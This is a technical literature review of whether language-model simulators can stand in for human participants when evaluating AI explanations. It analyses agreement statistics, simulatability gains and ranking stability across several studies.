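A yes/no answer is easy to compare with a prediction, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore broke explanations into small pieces of information and checked whether each piece appeared where it should. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, its summary of a new article should include that article's key event.

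GPT-4 Turbo produced the outputs and explanations, wrote the new inputs and divided the explanations into pieces. Student annotators, three for news summaries and three for medical advice, then checked whether each piece appeared in the new input and in the model's new output. GPT-4 Turbo did the same checks with similar instructions.

| Cohen's kappa between | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
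| Two people, by pair | 0.35, 0.57, 0.71 | 0.73, 0.74, 0.76 |
| Two people, average | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| A person and GPT-4 Turbo, by person | 0.48, 0.64, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.68, 0.74 |
| A person and GPT-4 Turbo, average | 0.61 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other on news summaries, but less on medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues consider the agreement high enough in both cases to automate the annotation.

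Individual results varied a lot around the averages. The news annotators' kappas ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, and one of them made only 73 judgements, while the others made 263 and 213. For each type of explanation, only three samples went to all the annotators in a group, so one awkward article could have greatly affected the human figure.

Good agreement at this step also doesn't show that the earlier steps were done correctly, because a person and a machine can agree perfectly on whether a piece of the explanation appears in a text even if that piece should not have been listed. Annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had divided the explanation correctly in 96% of the news cases but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation had offered it as a cause.

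### Judging implications and guessing behaviour

The annotators of the summaries and medical advice saw the model's output, so they did not predict it. Those who judged entailment did not see the output, but they were instructed to infer whatever answer the explanation implied, which is different from guessing what the model would do.

An example from the prompt Chen and colleagues wrote for their simulators shows the difference. A model's explanation gives an elephant's weight as about one pound and a macaque's as about 20, so the model's answer is that an elephant could not easily defeat a macaque. The follow-up question is whether an elephant can defeat a tiger. Someone judging what the explanation implies should answer "no", since a one-pound animal would lose, but someone guessing the model's behaviour might reasonably answer "yes", thinking the model will probably not repeat its silly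 mistake.

Matching people's inferences and predicting the model would often have led to different answers. On StrategyQA, the answers that people inferred from the model's explanations differed from its actual answers roughly a fifth of the time. A simulator that drew exactly the same inferences would have a kappa of 1 with those people and would mispredict the model just as often. A person who knew the model well could predict it better by ignoring some of its explanations, but would then disagree with the simulator.

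The entailment task also leaves out many of the hardest cases. Only about 59% of the StrategyQA follow-up questions counted as answerable from the explanation. On the rest, an annotator could say that the explanation implied neither answer, but someone predicting the model's behaviour would still have to choose yes or no. They would have to rely on what they know about the subject and about language models. People and machines probably differ more in that knowledge than in their ability to follow a stated argument.

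Agreement on guesses can also be misleading, because people can solve the task themselves, a shortcut that Poché and colleagues suspect simulators take. Suppose a person and a simulator both ignore the explanations and answer balanced yes/no questions themselves, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors. They will agree on 82% of items, with a kappa of 0.64, without having learned anything about the task model. That kappa is higher than any between a person and GPT-4 on StrategyQA or SHP. Researchers could detect this shortcut by reporting agreement separately for the items that the task model got wrong.

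The entailment results do support Chen and colleagues' use of them. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how often a model's behaviour matches what its explanation implies, so the judge only has to draw the implications that people would draw. Measuring a simulatability gain requires more, because the gain also depends on what the observer would predict without an explanation. Entailment offers little guidance about that prediction, since a "yes" to one question, without an explanation, rarely implies an answer to another.

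### Newer simulators

Later studies have used stronger models but added little evidence about individual predictions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) replaced the participants in an experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023) with seven language models. Participants first saw 16 decisions by an app, each with an explanation, and rated how helpful the explanations were. They then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases without explanations and rated their confidence. For some participants, the app judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, and for others, whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe.

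The original study tested whether familiarity, the type of explanation, or the combination of the two affected each of the three responses, which gives nine statistical conclusions. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of them. Qwen reproduced all the conclusions about predictions, although its accuracy differed from people's, particularly on the chemicals. The models did worst on confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

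These comparisons are between whole studies, so a model could reach the same conclusions as people without making the same predictions on individual cases. Averaging several runs of a model adds to this problem because the average does not correspond to any one person's predictions. Averaging did bring the model's conclusions closer to the human ones in 11 of 14 comparisons, and it never moved them further away.

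The most direct recent evidence, Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations, is less encouraging. People had to guess a model's answer rather than give their own opinion. GPT-3.5-turbo matched about 60% of their yes/no predictions and the stronger GPT-4.1 about 57%, with or without explanations. People had to choose yes or no, but the GPT models could also decline to guess, which may partly explain the low figures.

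Few studies have compared simulators released since then with people. In their reading-comprehension experiments, Hong and Roth used GPT-5-mini and repeated one set of tests with DeepSeek-R1, but they did not compare either model's predictions with human predictions. They justify using a language model by citing research in which such models approximated human judgements, but much of that research is about rating the quality of answers, which is a different task. They say that how closely the simulators' predictions match human thinking is an open question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses five simulators, the strongest of which, Claude Opus 4.8, is far more capable than any model that Chen and colleagues compared with people.

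Agreement has not necessarily risen along with capability. A stronger model should be better at working out what an explanation implies, and its judgements of entailment may well be closer to a careful human consensus than GPT-4's were. But when a simulator has to guess, it will sometimes be right where people are wrong, because it knows more than they do about the subject or about how language models behave. These correct guesses make it better at predicting the task model but lower its agreement with the people it is supposed to represent.

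## Do simulator scores identify the explanations that help people?

A simulator that often disagrees with people about individual predictions could still be useful if its scores identified the explanations that help people most. To test this, researchers need to know which explanations those are, and there is little evidence from human studies.

### Which explanations helped people?

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two classifiers. One labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the other uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

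- LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and lists the features with the largest weights.
- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the classifier will very probably keep its prediction.
- Prototype shows the known case that the classifier treats as most similar.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction.
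- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward tests, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the classifier's outputs on new items. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual tests, they predicted outputs on edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
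|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

*Change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns divide the responses by dataset, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.*

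Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's on the income records and Prototype's in the counterfactual tests. Even if no explanation helped anyone, about one in 20 such tests would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance.

These results cannot establish a ranking of the methods. On the income records, LIME's gain was 6.2 points larger than Anchor's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. The order of the methods also nearly reversed between the datasets. LIME ranked first on income records and fourth on film reviews, while Composite ranked last on income records and first on reviews. Kendall's τ between the two columns is −0.8, so a simulator that reproduced the income ranking exactly would get nine of the ten pairs wrong on the reviews. Hase and Bansal suggest that a method may work in one domain and not in another, but with intervals this wide,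 chance could account for much of the reversal.

No group of participants repeated the tests without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. This would not affect the ranking if practice helped equally with every method.

Memory is more likely to affect the ranking. Participants in the forward tests could not look back at the examples, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Prototype explanations did well only in the counterfactual tests, and Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people see them next to the input. A language model with all 16 examples in its prompt does not have this limitation, so Prototype explanations could help it in forward tests where they do not help people.

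### Agents trained for one task

The best evidence for simulators comes from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. Its method, SimEvals, starts with a question that people might use explanations to answer. The researchers generate many examples, each pairing the information a participant would see with the correct answer. They then train a small neural network, called an agent, for each explanation method, plus one that gets no explanations, and test each agent on new examples. The agents learn how to use the explanations only from the training examples.

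The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks. They took the human results for the first task, predicting the income classifier's outputs, from Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 20 people per condition on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

In the furniture task, participants saw an item's height, its length and the price a model gave it, then judged whether the model would give a higher price if the length increased. In the faulty-data task, they looked at plots covering 1,000 people and judged whether a model's training data contained an error that replaced some high earners' ages with the average. The faulty-data task is about how a model was trained rather than what it will output, so it does not test simulatability in the usual sense.

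These studies also use SHAP and generalised additive models (GAMs) as explanation methods. SHAP gives each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. A GAM adds up a separate effect for each feature, so people can read the explanation directly from the model.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy (%) | Agent's gain | People's accuracy (%) | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
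| Income | None | 82.3 | | 70.7 ± 6.9 | |
| | LIME | 94.2 | +11.9 | 81.9 ± 8.8 | +11.3 |
| | Anchor | 89.2 | +6.9 | 75.8 ± 8.5 | +5.0 |
| Furniture | None | 55.6 | | 48.6 ± 5.6 | |
| | LIME | 94.5 | +38.9 | 69.4 ± 12.4 | +20.8 |
| | GAM | 53.5 | −2.1 | 45.7 ± 7.2 | −2.9 |
| | SHAP | 52.5 | −3.1 | 41.4 ± 6.1 | −7.2 |
| Faulty data | None | 67.3 | | 40.7 ± 5.2 | |
| | SHAP | 100 | +32.7 | 67.4 ± 11.5 | +26.7 |
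| | GAM | 100 | +32.7 | 64.4 ± 7.2 | +23.7 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | +8.6 | 48.0 ± 5.4 | +7.3 |

*Gains are in percentage points. Agents for the first two tasks trained on 16 examples. In the faulty-data task, "None" means that agents and people saw the model's predictions without explanations.*

In both new studies, the agents did best with the methods that helped people most. On the furniture task, people were significantly more accurate with LIME than with any alternative. On the faulty-data task, they were significantly more accurate with SHAP or GAM than with LIME or no explanation. A simulator that always favoured LIME would therefore have agreed with the human results only on the furniture task.

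LIME suits the furniture task because its weight for length estimates how the price changes with length, so the sign of the weight usually gives the answer. SHAP's score for length measures how much the item's current length contributes to its price. That contribution can be positive even if a longer item would be cheaper.

LIME improved the agent's score nearly twice as much as it improved people's. People's scores with LIME varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, and the researchers think that many participants, but not all, learned how to use it. If two in five had mastered it and the rest had guessed, the average would be 70%, with a similar spread. The agent's score would then be a fair guide to how well a successful participant can do, but a poor guide to the average.

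With SHAP, people averaged 41.4%, and the confidence interval lies entirely below 50%, so they may have done worse than guessing. In a pilot study with more detailed instructions, many participants assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. An agent that starts with this assumption will lose it during training when the examples contradict it. Trained agents can therefore show that an explanation contains useful information, but they are bad at detecting explanations people habitually misread.

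On the faulty-data task, people's gains look close to the agents' gains partly because people without explanations scored only 40.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, since half of the models had faulty data. Measured from 50%, people gained about 17 points with SHAP and 14 with GAM, roughly half of what the agents gained.

The income task gives the closest match in the table, but it is the weakest comparison. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the forward-test items, whereas the agents received an explanation of each item they had to predict. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* reports in an appendix that the LIME explanation included LIME's estimate of the classifier's output. When the agents received only LIME's weights, their accuracy after 16 training examples was 86.3%, below the 89.2% with Anchor. Accuracy was also higher with Anchor after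 32 and 100 examples, and higher with LIME only after 1,000. These differences are within the margin of error, but they mean that the apparent agreement with people about LIME and Anchor depends on giving the agents LIME's estimate of the output they had to predict.

The human figures for this task also combine forward and counterfactual tests, while the agents did only forward simulation. Hase and Bansal balanced their items between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, but the published procedure for the agents does not include this step.

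The researchers recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, but warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. Human tests are still necessary, as the researchers found when pilot participants struggled with three or more features in the furniture task, which led them to limit it to two. They also note that Pruthi and colleagues, who trained student models without imitating a human study, got significantly different results from people and from machines.

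### When does a simulator preserve the human ranking?

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition for when a simulator will rank two explanation methods as people do. Let μ_H(A) and μ_H(B) be people's average scores with methods A and B, and let ε(A) and ε(B) be the amounts by which the simulator's averages differ from them. The simulator keeps the human order if

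|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ_H(A) − μ_H(B)|

Equal errors therefore cancel out. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because unequal errors can also widen the gap in the right direction.

The furniture results include one case where the agent's scores kept the human order and one where they reversed it. After 16 training examples, the agent scored 25.1 points higher than people with LIME and 7.0 points higher without explanations. The 18.1-point difference between these errors is smaller than the 20.8-point gap between people's two scores, so LIME stayed ahead. After 1,000 examples, the agent scored 23.5 points higher than people with SHAP and 11.7 points higher without explanations. This 11.8-point difference is larger than the 7.2-point gap between people's scores, and the order reversed. People did worse with SHAP than without explanations, while the agent did better.

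With 16 training examples, the agents ranked all four furniture conditions in the same order as people did, giving a Kendall's τ of 1. With 1,000 examples, LIME still ranked first, but the three conditions below it appeared in reverse order, so τ was 0. The differences among those three are too small to be reliable for either the agents or the people, so these results can only test whether the simulator ranks LIME first.

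Kenny and colleagues also had 14 general-purpose models that accept text and images take the place of participants in adaptations of five published studies. Most of these studies measured something other than how well people predict a model's output, such as whether explanations made people want to watch a recommended film. On that question, GPT-5's average ratings for six kinds of explanation correlated with people's at 0.90.

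In another of the five studies, 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three dashboards to improve a classifier's training data. The dashboard that combined information about the data with explanations of the classifier produced the best results, followed by the one with only the data information and then the one with only the explanations. Kenny and colleagues gave each of 14 models five attempts at the same task and repeated this with 100 different splits of the data. The rank correlation with the human order was positive for 12 of the models, and for five of those the whole confidence interval was above zero.

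This is modest support. Three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with the human order, so about seven of 14 random rankings would too. Twelve is clearly more than seven, though related models may succeed or fail together. The confidence intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human ranking, so they show whether a model would produce the same order again, but not whether another group of professionals would. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that rankings are fragile when human averages are close, as they were in this study.

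The gaps were even smaller in a study that taught people about blood alcohol levels and then tested them on new cases. Participants scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in the control group. If a simulator's error differed by three points between two neighbouring conditions, it could reverse their order. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to supplement user tests, not replace them.

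### Two points for people, fifteen or thirty for simulators

In Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations, people and prompted simulators did the same basic task but had very different gains. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. They saw GPT-4's answer to an original question and predicted how it would answer yes/no follow-up questions.

The study used 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each. Language models wrote three of the follow-ups freely. The other four followed a pattern of changing an assumption, replacing a key term, changing a word such as "all" to "some", or adding background facts. In one example, GPT-4 answers that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asks whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation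 includes the different shape and weight, which would no longer matter, and the likely damage to the Oscars, which might still matter.

Explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each type, this is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth do not give a margin of error. If explanations switched one prediction in five between right and wrong, the margin would be at least three points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

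The simulators improved far more: GPT-3.5 by about 30 points and the stronger GPT-4.1 by about 15, averaged over all the models, explanations and questions in the study. But these gains are not comparable with the human one. People had to choose yes or no even if they had no idea, while the simulators could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A simulator's overall accuracy is therefore

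overall accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

An explanation can raise this score just by making the simulator more willing to answer. These are the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote:

| Simulator | Explanation shown | Questions answered (%) | Accuracy on answered questions (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
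| GPT-3.5 | No | 56.6 | 84.3 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 91.4 | 88.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 76.8 | 86.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose by 14.9 points, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only 2.1. The smaller figure probably understates the benefit, since the questions GPT-4.1 answered only after reading an explanation were presumably harder than the others. A fairer comparison would have made the simulators guess instead of declining to answer. If they had guessed right on half of the questions they declined, GPT-4.1 would have gained about 7 points and GPT-3.5 about 16. People's accuracy on follow-ups written by GPT-4 rose by one point, from 46% to 47%.

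The same figures help explain why GPT-3.5, the weaker simulator, gained more from explanations. With explanations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 did almost equally well. Without them, the two were about equally accurate on the questions they answered, but GPT-3.5 declined almost twice as many. The difference in gains on these questions therefore came more from how often each simulator declined to answer than from how well it understood the explanations.

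Some other rows of the published results contain inconsistent numbers. One lists GPT-4.1 as answering 52.8% of the questions but predicting 56.1% correctly. The averages of 30 and 15 points are approximate because they include these rows.

Some differences between the simulators' task and the people's would have remained even if the simulators had been forced to guess. The simulators had to decide whether GPT-4's original answer and explanation let them infer its next answer, which is stricter than making a best guess. They were also given many more questions than the 50 used with people.

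The simulators' gains from explanations poorly predicted which questions explanations would make easier for people. When the follow-up question included background facts, human accuracy rose the most with explanations, from 76% to 82%, but GPT-4.1's rose the least, by one to two points. GPT-4.1 already answered more than 80% of these questions correctly without an explanation. But the human gain was only six points, so another group of participants might not show the same pattern.

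GPT-4.1's agreement with people also changed greatly for some kinds of follow-up, although the average was about 57% both with and without explanations. Once both people and GPT-4.1 had explanations, agreement rose from 34% to 60% when the follow-up changed an assumption, and fell from 66% to 48% when it added background facts.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. With explanations, people and GPT-4.1 each predicted about 82% of GPT-4's answers to such questions correctly. If both were that accurate on the same items, they would both be right, and so agree, on at least 64% of them. Either GPT-4.1 did much worse than usual on the items people saw, or one of the figures is wrong.

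None of this shows whether the simulators would choose the explanations that help people. Hong and Roth compared step-by-step reasoning with justifications written after the answer, and the simulators gained about the same from both. But the paper reports people's results only by type of question, so we can't tell whether simulators and people would rank the two types of explanation the same way. The study does test whether simulators predict how much explanations help people, and they did this badly.

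### Explanations that people like

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. One participant expected GPT-4 to judge police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth use this example to show how a persuasive detail can lead someone to abandon a correct prediction. If explanations can be convincing without being useful, people's ratings of an explanation will not measure how much it helps them.

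Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system made its prediction. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the same person's chance of predicting correctly. The range for the income records was almost identical. These intervals allow for a modest relationship, but people's ratings were not a reliable guide to their own performance. Composite explanations were among the two highest-rated kinds on both datasets, yet they raised accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points.

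Simulator scores do not match people's ratings well either. Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale and compared the 902 ratings with their T5 simulator's results. People gave similar ratings to explanations that corrected T5's wrong predictions and those that made its correct predictions wrong. Among leaking explanations for the commonsense questions, the first group averaged 2.58 and the second 2.39, while explanations that made no difference to T5 averaged slightly higher, at 2.65.

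Label leakage, meaning that T5 could infer the answer from the explanation alone, was the best predictor of a high rating. LAS, which is designed to limit the credit for leakage, did not predict ratings. The relationship between leakage and ratings was statistically clear on both datasets but small, with leaking explanations rated 0.14 points higher on the commonsense questions and 0.19 higher on SNLI. Crowdworkers may prefer explanations that argue clearly for an answer, and these usually reveal it.

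Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between an explanation's usefulness and its plausibility, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent people find it. They measured usefulness as precision, or how often the answers an explanation implied for follow-up questions matched the model's actual answers. For each question, they compared four explanations, one from each combination of two models and two ways of explaining, to see whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The correlation was almost zero (0.012, or 0.021 using ranks). Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so random disagreement between raters cannot explain the whole result.

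Noise in the precision scores could still hide a weak relationship. Only about six of the ten machine-written follow-up questions for each StrategyQA explanation were answerable, so each precision score is based on few answers. If an explanation's true precision is 80%, its score on six questions will typically be off by about 16 points.

Neither finding is evidence that simulators fail to represent people. On StrategyQA, Chen and colleagues' precision scores came from human judgements of what the explanations implied, without a simulator. The result can show only that an explanation people find plausible may still mislead them about the model.

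The crowd ratings did involve a simulator, but they measured whether people approved of an explanation, while T5's gain measured whether the explanation improved T5's predictions. If people don't give higher ratings to the explanations that help them, the scores from a simulator that identified those explanations perfectly would also differ from the ratings. The stronger evidence against using T5 in place of people comes from the 600-item test, in which the researchers made the predictions themselves and their gains were only weakly related to T5's.

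## Do rankings change with the simulator's size, family or prompt?

The evidence against using T5 in place of people covers only one simulator. Another model, or T5 after a second round of training, might have made better or worse use of the same explanations. If the ranking of explanation methods changes whenever researchers switch simulators or reword a prompt, it is a poor guide to the quality of the explanations.

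### Retraining and replacing T5

Hase and colleagues provided the earliest evidence in 2020, when they repeated their experiments with new random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. These are the LAS scores (simulatability gains adjusted for leakage) from the three rounds:

| Explanations | SNLI, round 1 | SNLI, round 2 | SNLI, round 3 | CQA, round 1 | CQA, round 2 | CQA, round 3 |
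|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| MT-RE | −15.8 | −5.6 | −4.7 | −7.1 | −5.4 | −3.5 |
| MT-RA | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| ST-RE | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| ST-RA | 6.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 13.4 |

On SNLI, ST-RA's explanations came first in two rounds, and human explanations came first in the third by 0.2 points. Even ST-RA's 2.4-point lead in the first round was too small to establish an order, because the margins of error were 2.0 points for human explanations and 4.5 for ST-RA's. On CQA, human explanations came first in every round, and only MT-RA and ST-RE changed places.

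MT-RE came last every time, but its SNLI score rose by more than ten points after retraining. Its margin of error in the first round was only 1.8. Hase and colleagues calculated the margins by bootstrap, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different sample of test items. The margins therefore don't include variation from retraining the models.

For the four artificial systems, each new seed changed both the task model and the simulator. The human explanations are a cleaner test because only the simulator changed. Their SNLI scores ranged from 1.7 to 5.3, and this spread (3.7 points before rounding) is larger than the gap between first and third place in any SNLI round.

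The researchers also replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, a language model with a different architecture and different pretraining:

| Explanations (SNLI) | LAS with T5-Base | LAS with RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | −1.09 ± 2.69 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | −0.44 ± 0.95 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 4.74 ± 9.68 |

Human explanations fell from second place to last. But all three RoBERTa intervals include zero and overlap one another, so the RoBERTa results do not establish a ranking.

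The fall of 5.4 points for human explanations is harder to dismiss because it exceeds the margin of error on the difference, which would be about 3.3 points if the two scores were independent. However, T5's score in the second round was only 2.8 points above RoBERTa's, and the published comparison includes one RoBERTa score per method. Random variation between training runs could account for much of the difference.

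LAS is especially sensitive to the choice of simulator because the simulator also determines which explanations count as leaking the answer. Suppose that in a non-leaking group of 300 explanations, 30 turn a wrong prediction into a right one and 15 do the reverse, for a gain of 5 points. If a new simulator reclassifies ten of those 30 as leaking, the group's gain falls to 1.7 points and LAS falls by about 1.6 points, even if the new simulator's predictions match the old one's both with and without explanations.

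### Students that learn in different ways

Pruthi and colleagues varied the simulator more systematically. They compared seven methods of highlighting words, using student models that differed in architecture and in how they learned from the highlights. Agreement between the resulting rankings was moderate or high. Overall, the most effective highlights came from attention weights and from integrated gradients, which measures each word's effect as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. LIME and simple gradient maps were the least effective.

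The methods highlighted different words, so their results could easily have differed. LIME's top tenth of words overlapped with those of the other six methods by only 11% to 16%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The most similar pair, integrated gradients and layer conductance, overlapped by 49%.

Agreement on the order did not mean agreement on how much explanations help. This is how a BERT-base student performed when people supplied both the labels and the highlights:

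| Training reviews | No highlights (%) | Highlights guide attention (%) | Student also predicts highlights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 81.5 | 75.2 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

With 600 reviews, the same highlights improved one student's score by 6.0 points and lowered the other's by 0.3. As the number of reviews grew, the first student's gain shrank and the second's increased. A researcher who tested only the second student with 600 reviews would have concluded that human highlights don't help.

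Pruthi and colleagues therefore suggest averaging over many possible students S and training-set sizes n:

value of explanations = average over S and n of (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without)

In practice, they averaged over a small, varied set of students. This makes the result less sensitive to one student's quirks, but someone still has to choose which students to include.

### Four prompted simulators

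Poché and colleagues gave the same material to four language models in their replication of ConSim, the test in which a simulator learns about a classifier from a prompt. They compared prompts containing each kind of explanation with matching prompts that had no explanations. In this table, "gain" and "loss" mean a statistically significant difference, and a dash means no significant difference.

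| Simulator | Concepts for each class | Same, with examples | Same, with concepts behind each example | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gain | – | Gain | – | – |
| Phi-4 | Gain | Gain | Gain | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |

Qwen, Gemma and Phi made the same prediction in about 85% of cases, and all three improved most with concepts. With Llama, all five differences were negative.

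The 85% agreement is weak evidence that the three models used the explanations in the same way. Agreement was about as high, at 77% to 90%, when the simulator stayed the same and only the type of prompt changed. The models may have agreed mainly because they would classify the texts alike without any explanation.

Llama's size may not explain its results. It is the smallest of the four models, but it has only about a billion parameters fewer than Qwen, which gained from explanations. The two models also come from different developers and were released about two years apart, so their training data and methods differ. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare several sizes of one model family, trained in the same way, on the same items and prompts.

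Llama matched the task model less often, so Poché and colleagues suggest that it was a less capable simulator and consider dismissing its results. That may be right, but if researchers exclude simulators after seeing that they disagree, the remaining ones will always seem to agree. Researchers could avoid this by deciding in advance what test a simulator must pass to be included. For example, its predictions might have to improve when it reads explanations known to be true, as GPT-4's did in ALMANACS.

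The comparison also covers only one method of each type. The researchers chose sparse autoencoders, LIME and a small Qwen model's rationales because each ranked first in its type with Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator. They didn't test the other simulators on the full set of methods, so we don't know whether sparse autoencoders would also rank first among the six concept methods with Gemma or Phi.

Some indirect evidence suggests that other simulators would have produced a similar order. The three kinds of concept method that ranked highest in the original study, which used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, also ranked highest in the replication with Qwen-3.5-9B, although sparse autoencoders moved into first place. The match is more impressive because the task models and some of the datasets also changed. However, the replication's overall ranking includes prompts with hidden class names, which can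 reward label leakage.

### Five simulators rank eighteen models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the largest comparison between simulators. Its five simulators predicted the answers of 18 language models with and without the models' explanations:

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Accuracy with explanations (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 11.9 | 34 |
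| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 11.3 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 5.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 4.8 | 23 |

*NSG, the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieve, is calculated from the rounded accuracies.*

All five simulators gained from explanations on average. The gain was positive for 89 of the 90 pairings of a simulator with a task model, all except GPT-5 mini predicting Qwen 3 0.6B. But the average gain ranged from 4.8 to 11.9 points across simulators, so gains from different simulators are hard to compare.

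To find out whether the simulators ranked the 18 models alike, the researchers used Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. W was 0.75, which they describe as strong agreement. With m simulators and no ties, W can be converted to the average Spearman correlation between two of them:

average ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1) = (5 × 0.75 − 1) / 4 ≈ 0.69

Rankings can still differ considerably with a correlation of 0.69. Much of the agreement could also come from four small models (three from Qwen and one from Gemma) that have the lowest average NSG, between 11% and 24%. If all the simulators ranked these four last in the same order but ranked the other 14 at random, W would still average about 0.62. The researchers say that most rank changes involve models near the middle, whose scores do not differ significantly. Nine of the 18 models have an NSG between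 32.8% and 36.5%.

The researchers also tested how stable the ranking was when they averaged several simulators, comparing every possible group of two, three or four.

| Simulators in each group | W | Expected W if the simulators' scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.8 |

*The last column is an approximation that assumes independent scores with equal spread.*

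Averaging makes the ranking depend less on any one simulator. But W also rises because the groups overlap. Any two groups of four share three simulators, so their rankings would be similar even if the individual simulators' rankings were unrelated. A W of 0.950 therefore does not mean that five new simulators would reproduce the ranking almost exactly.

### Why stronger simulators gain less

The two simulators with the best baselines gained less than half as much as the other three, partly because they had fewer errors to correct. NSG adjusts for this, but their NSG was also about ten points lower, which might suggest that they made worse use of the explanations.

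The arithmetic of corrected and spoiled predictions offers another explanation. If a simulator's accuracy without explanations is b, and explanations correct a share c of its errors and spoil a share s of its correct predictions, then

gain = (1 − b)c − bs

NSG = c − s × b / (1 − b)

A simulator with a higher baseline has fewer errors to correct and more correct predictions to spoil, so its NSG is lower even if c and s are the same.

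The same two rates fit all five simulators fairly well. With c at 44% and s at 5.4%, the formula gives gains of 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B, 11.0 for gpt-oss-20b, 10.3 for Gemma, 5.5 for GPT-5 mini and 4.8 for Gemini. Only Gemma's figure differs from the reported gain by more than half a point. The simulators might therefore have been about equally good at using explanations, with their baselines accounting for nearly all the difference in gains. This is an inference from the published averages, which other rates could also fit. Counts of corrected and spoiled predictions for each simulator would show whether their rates were in fact similar.

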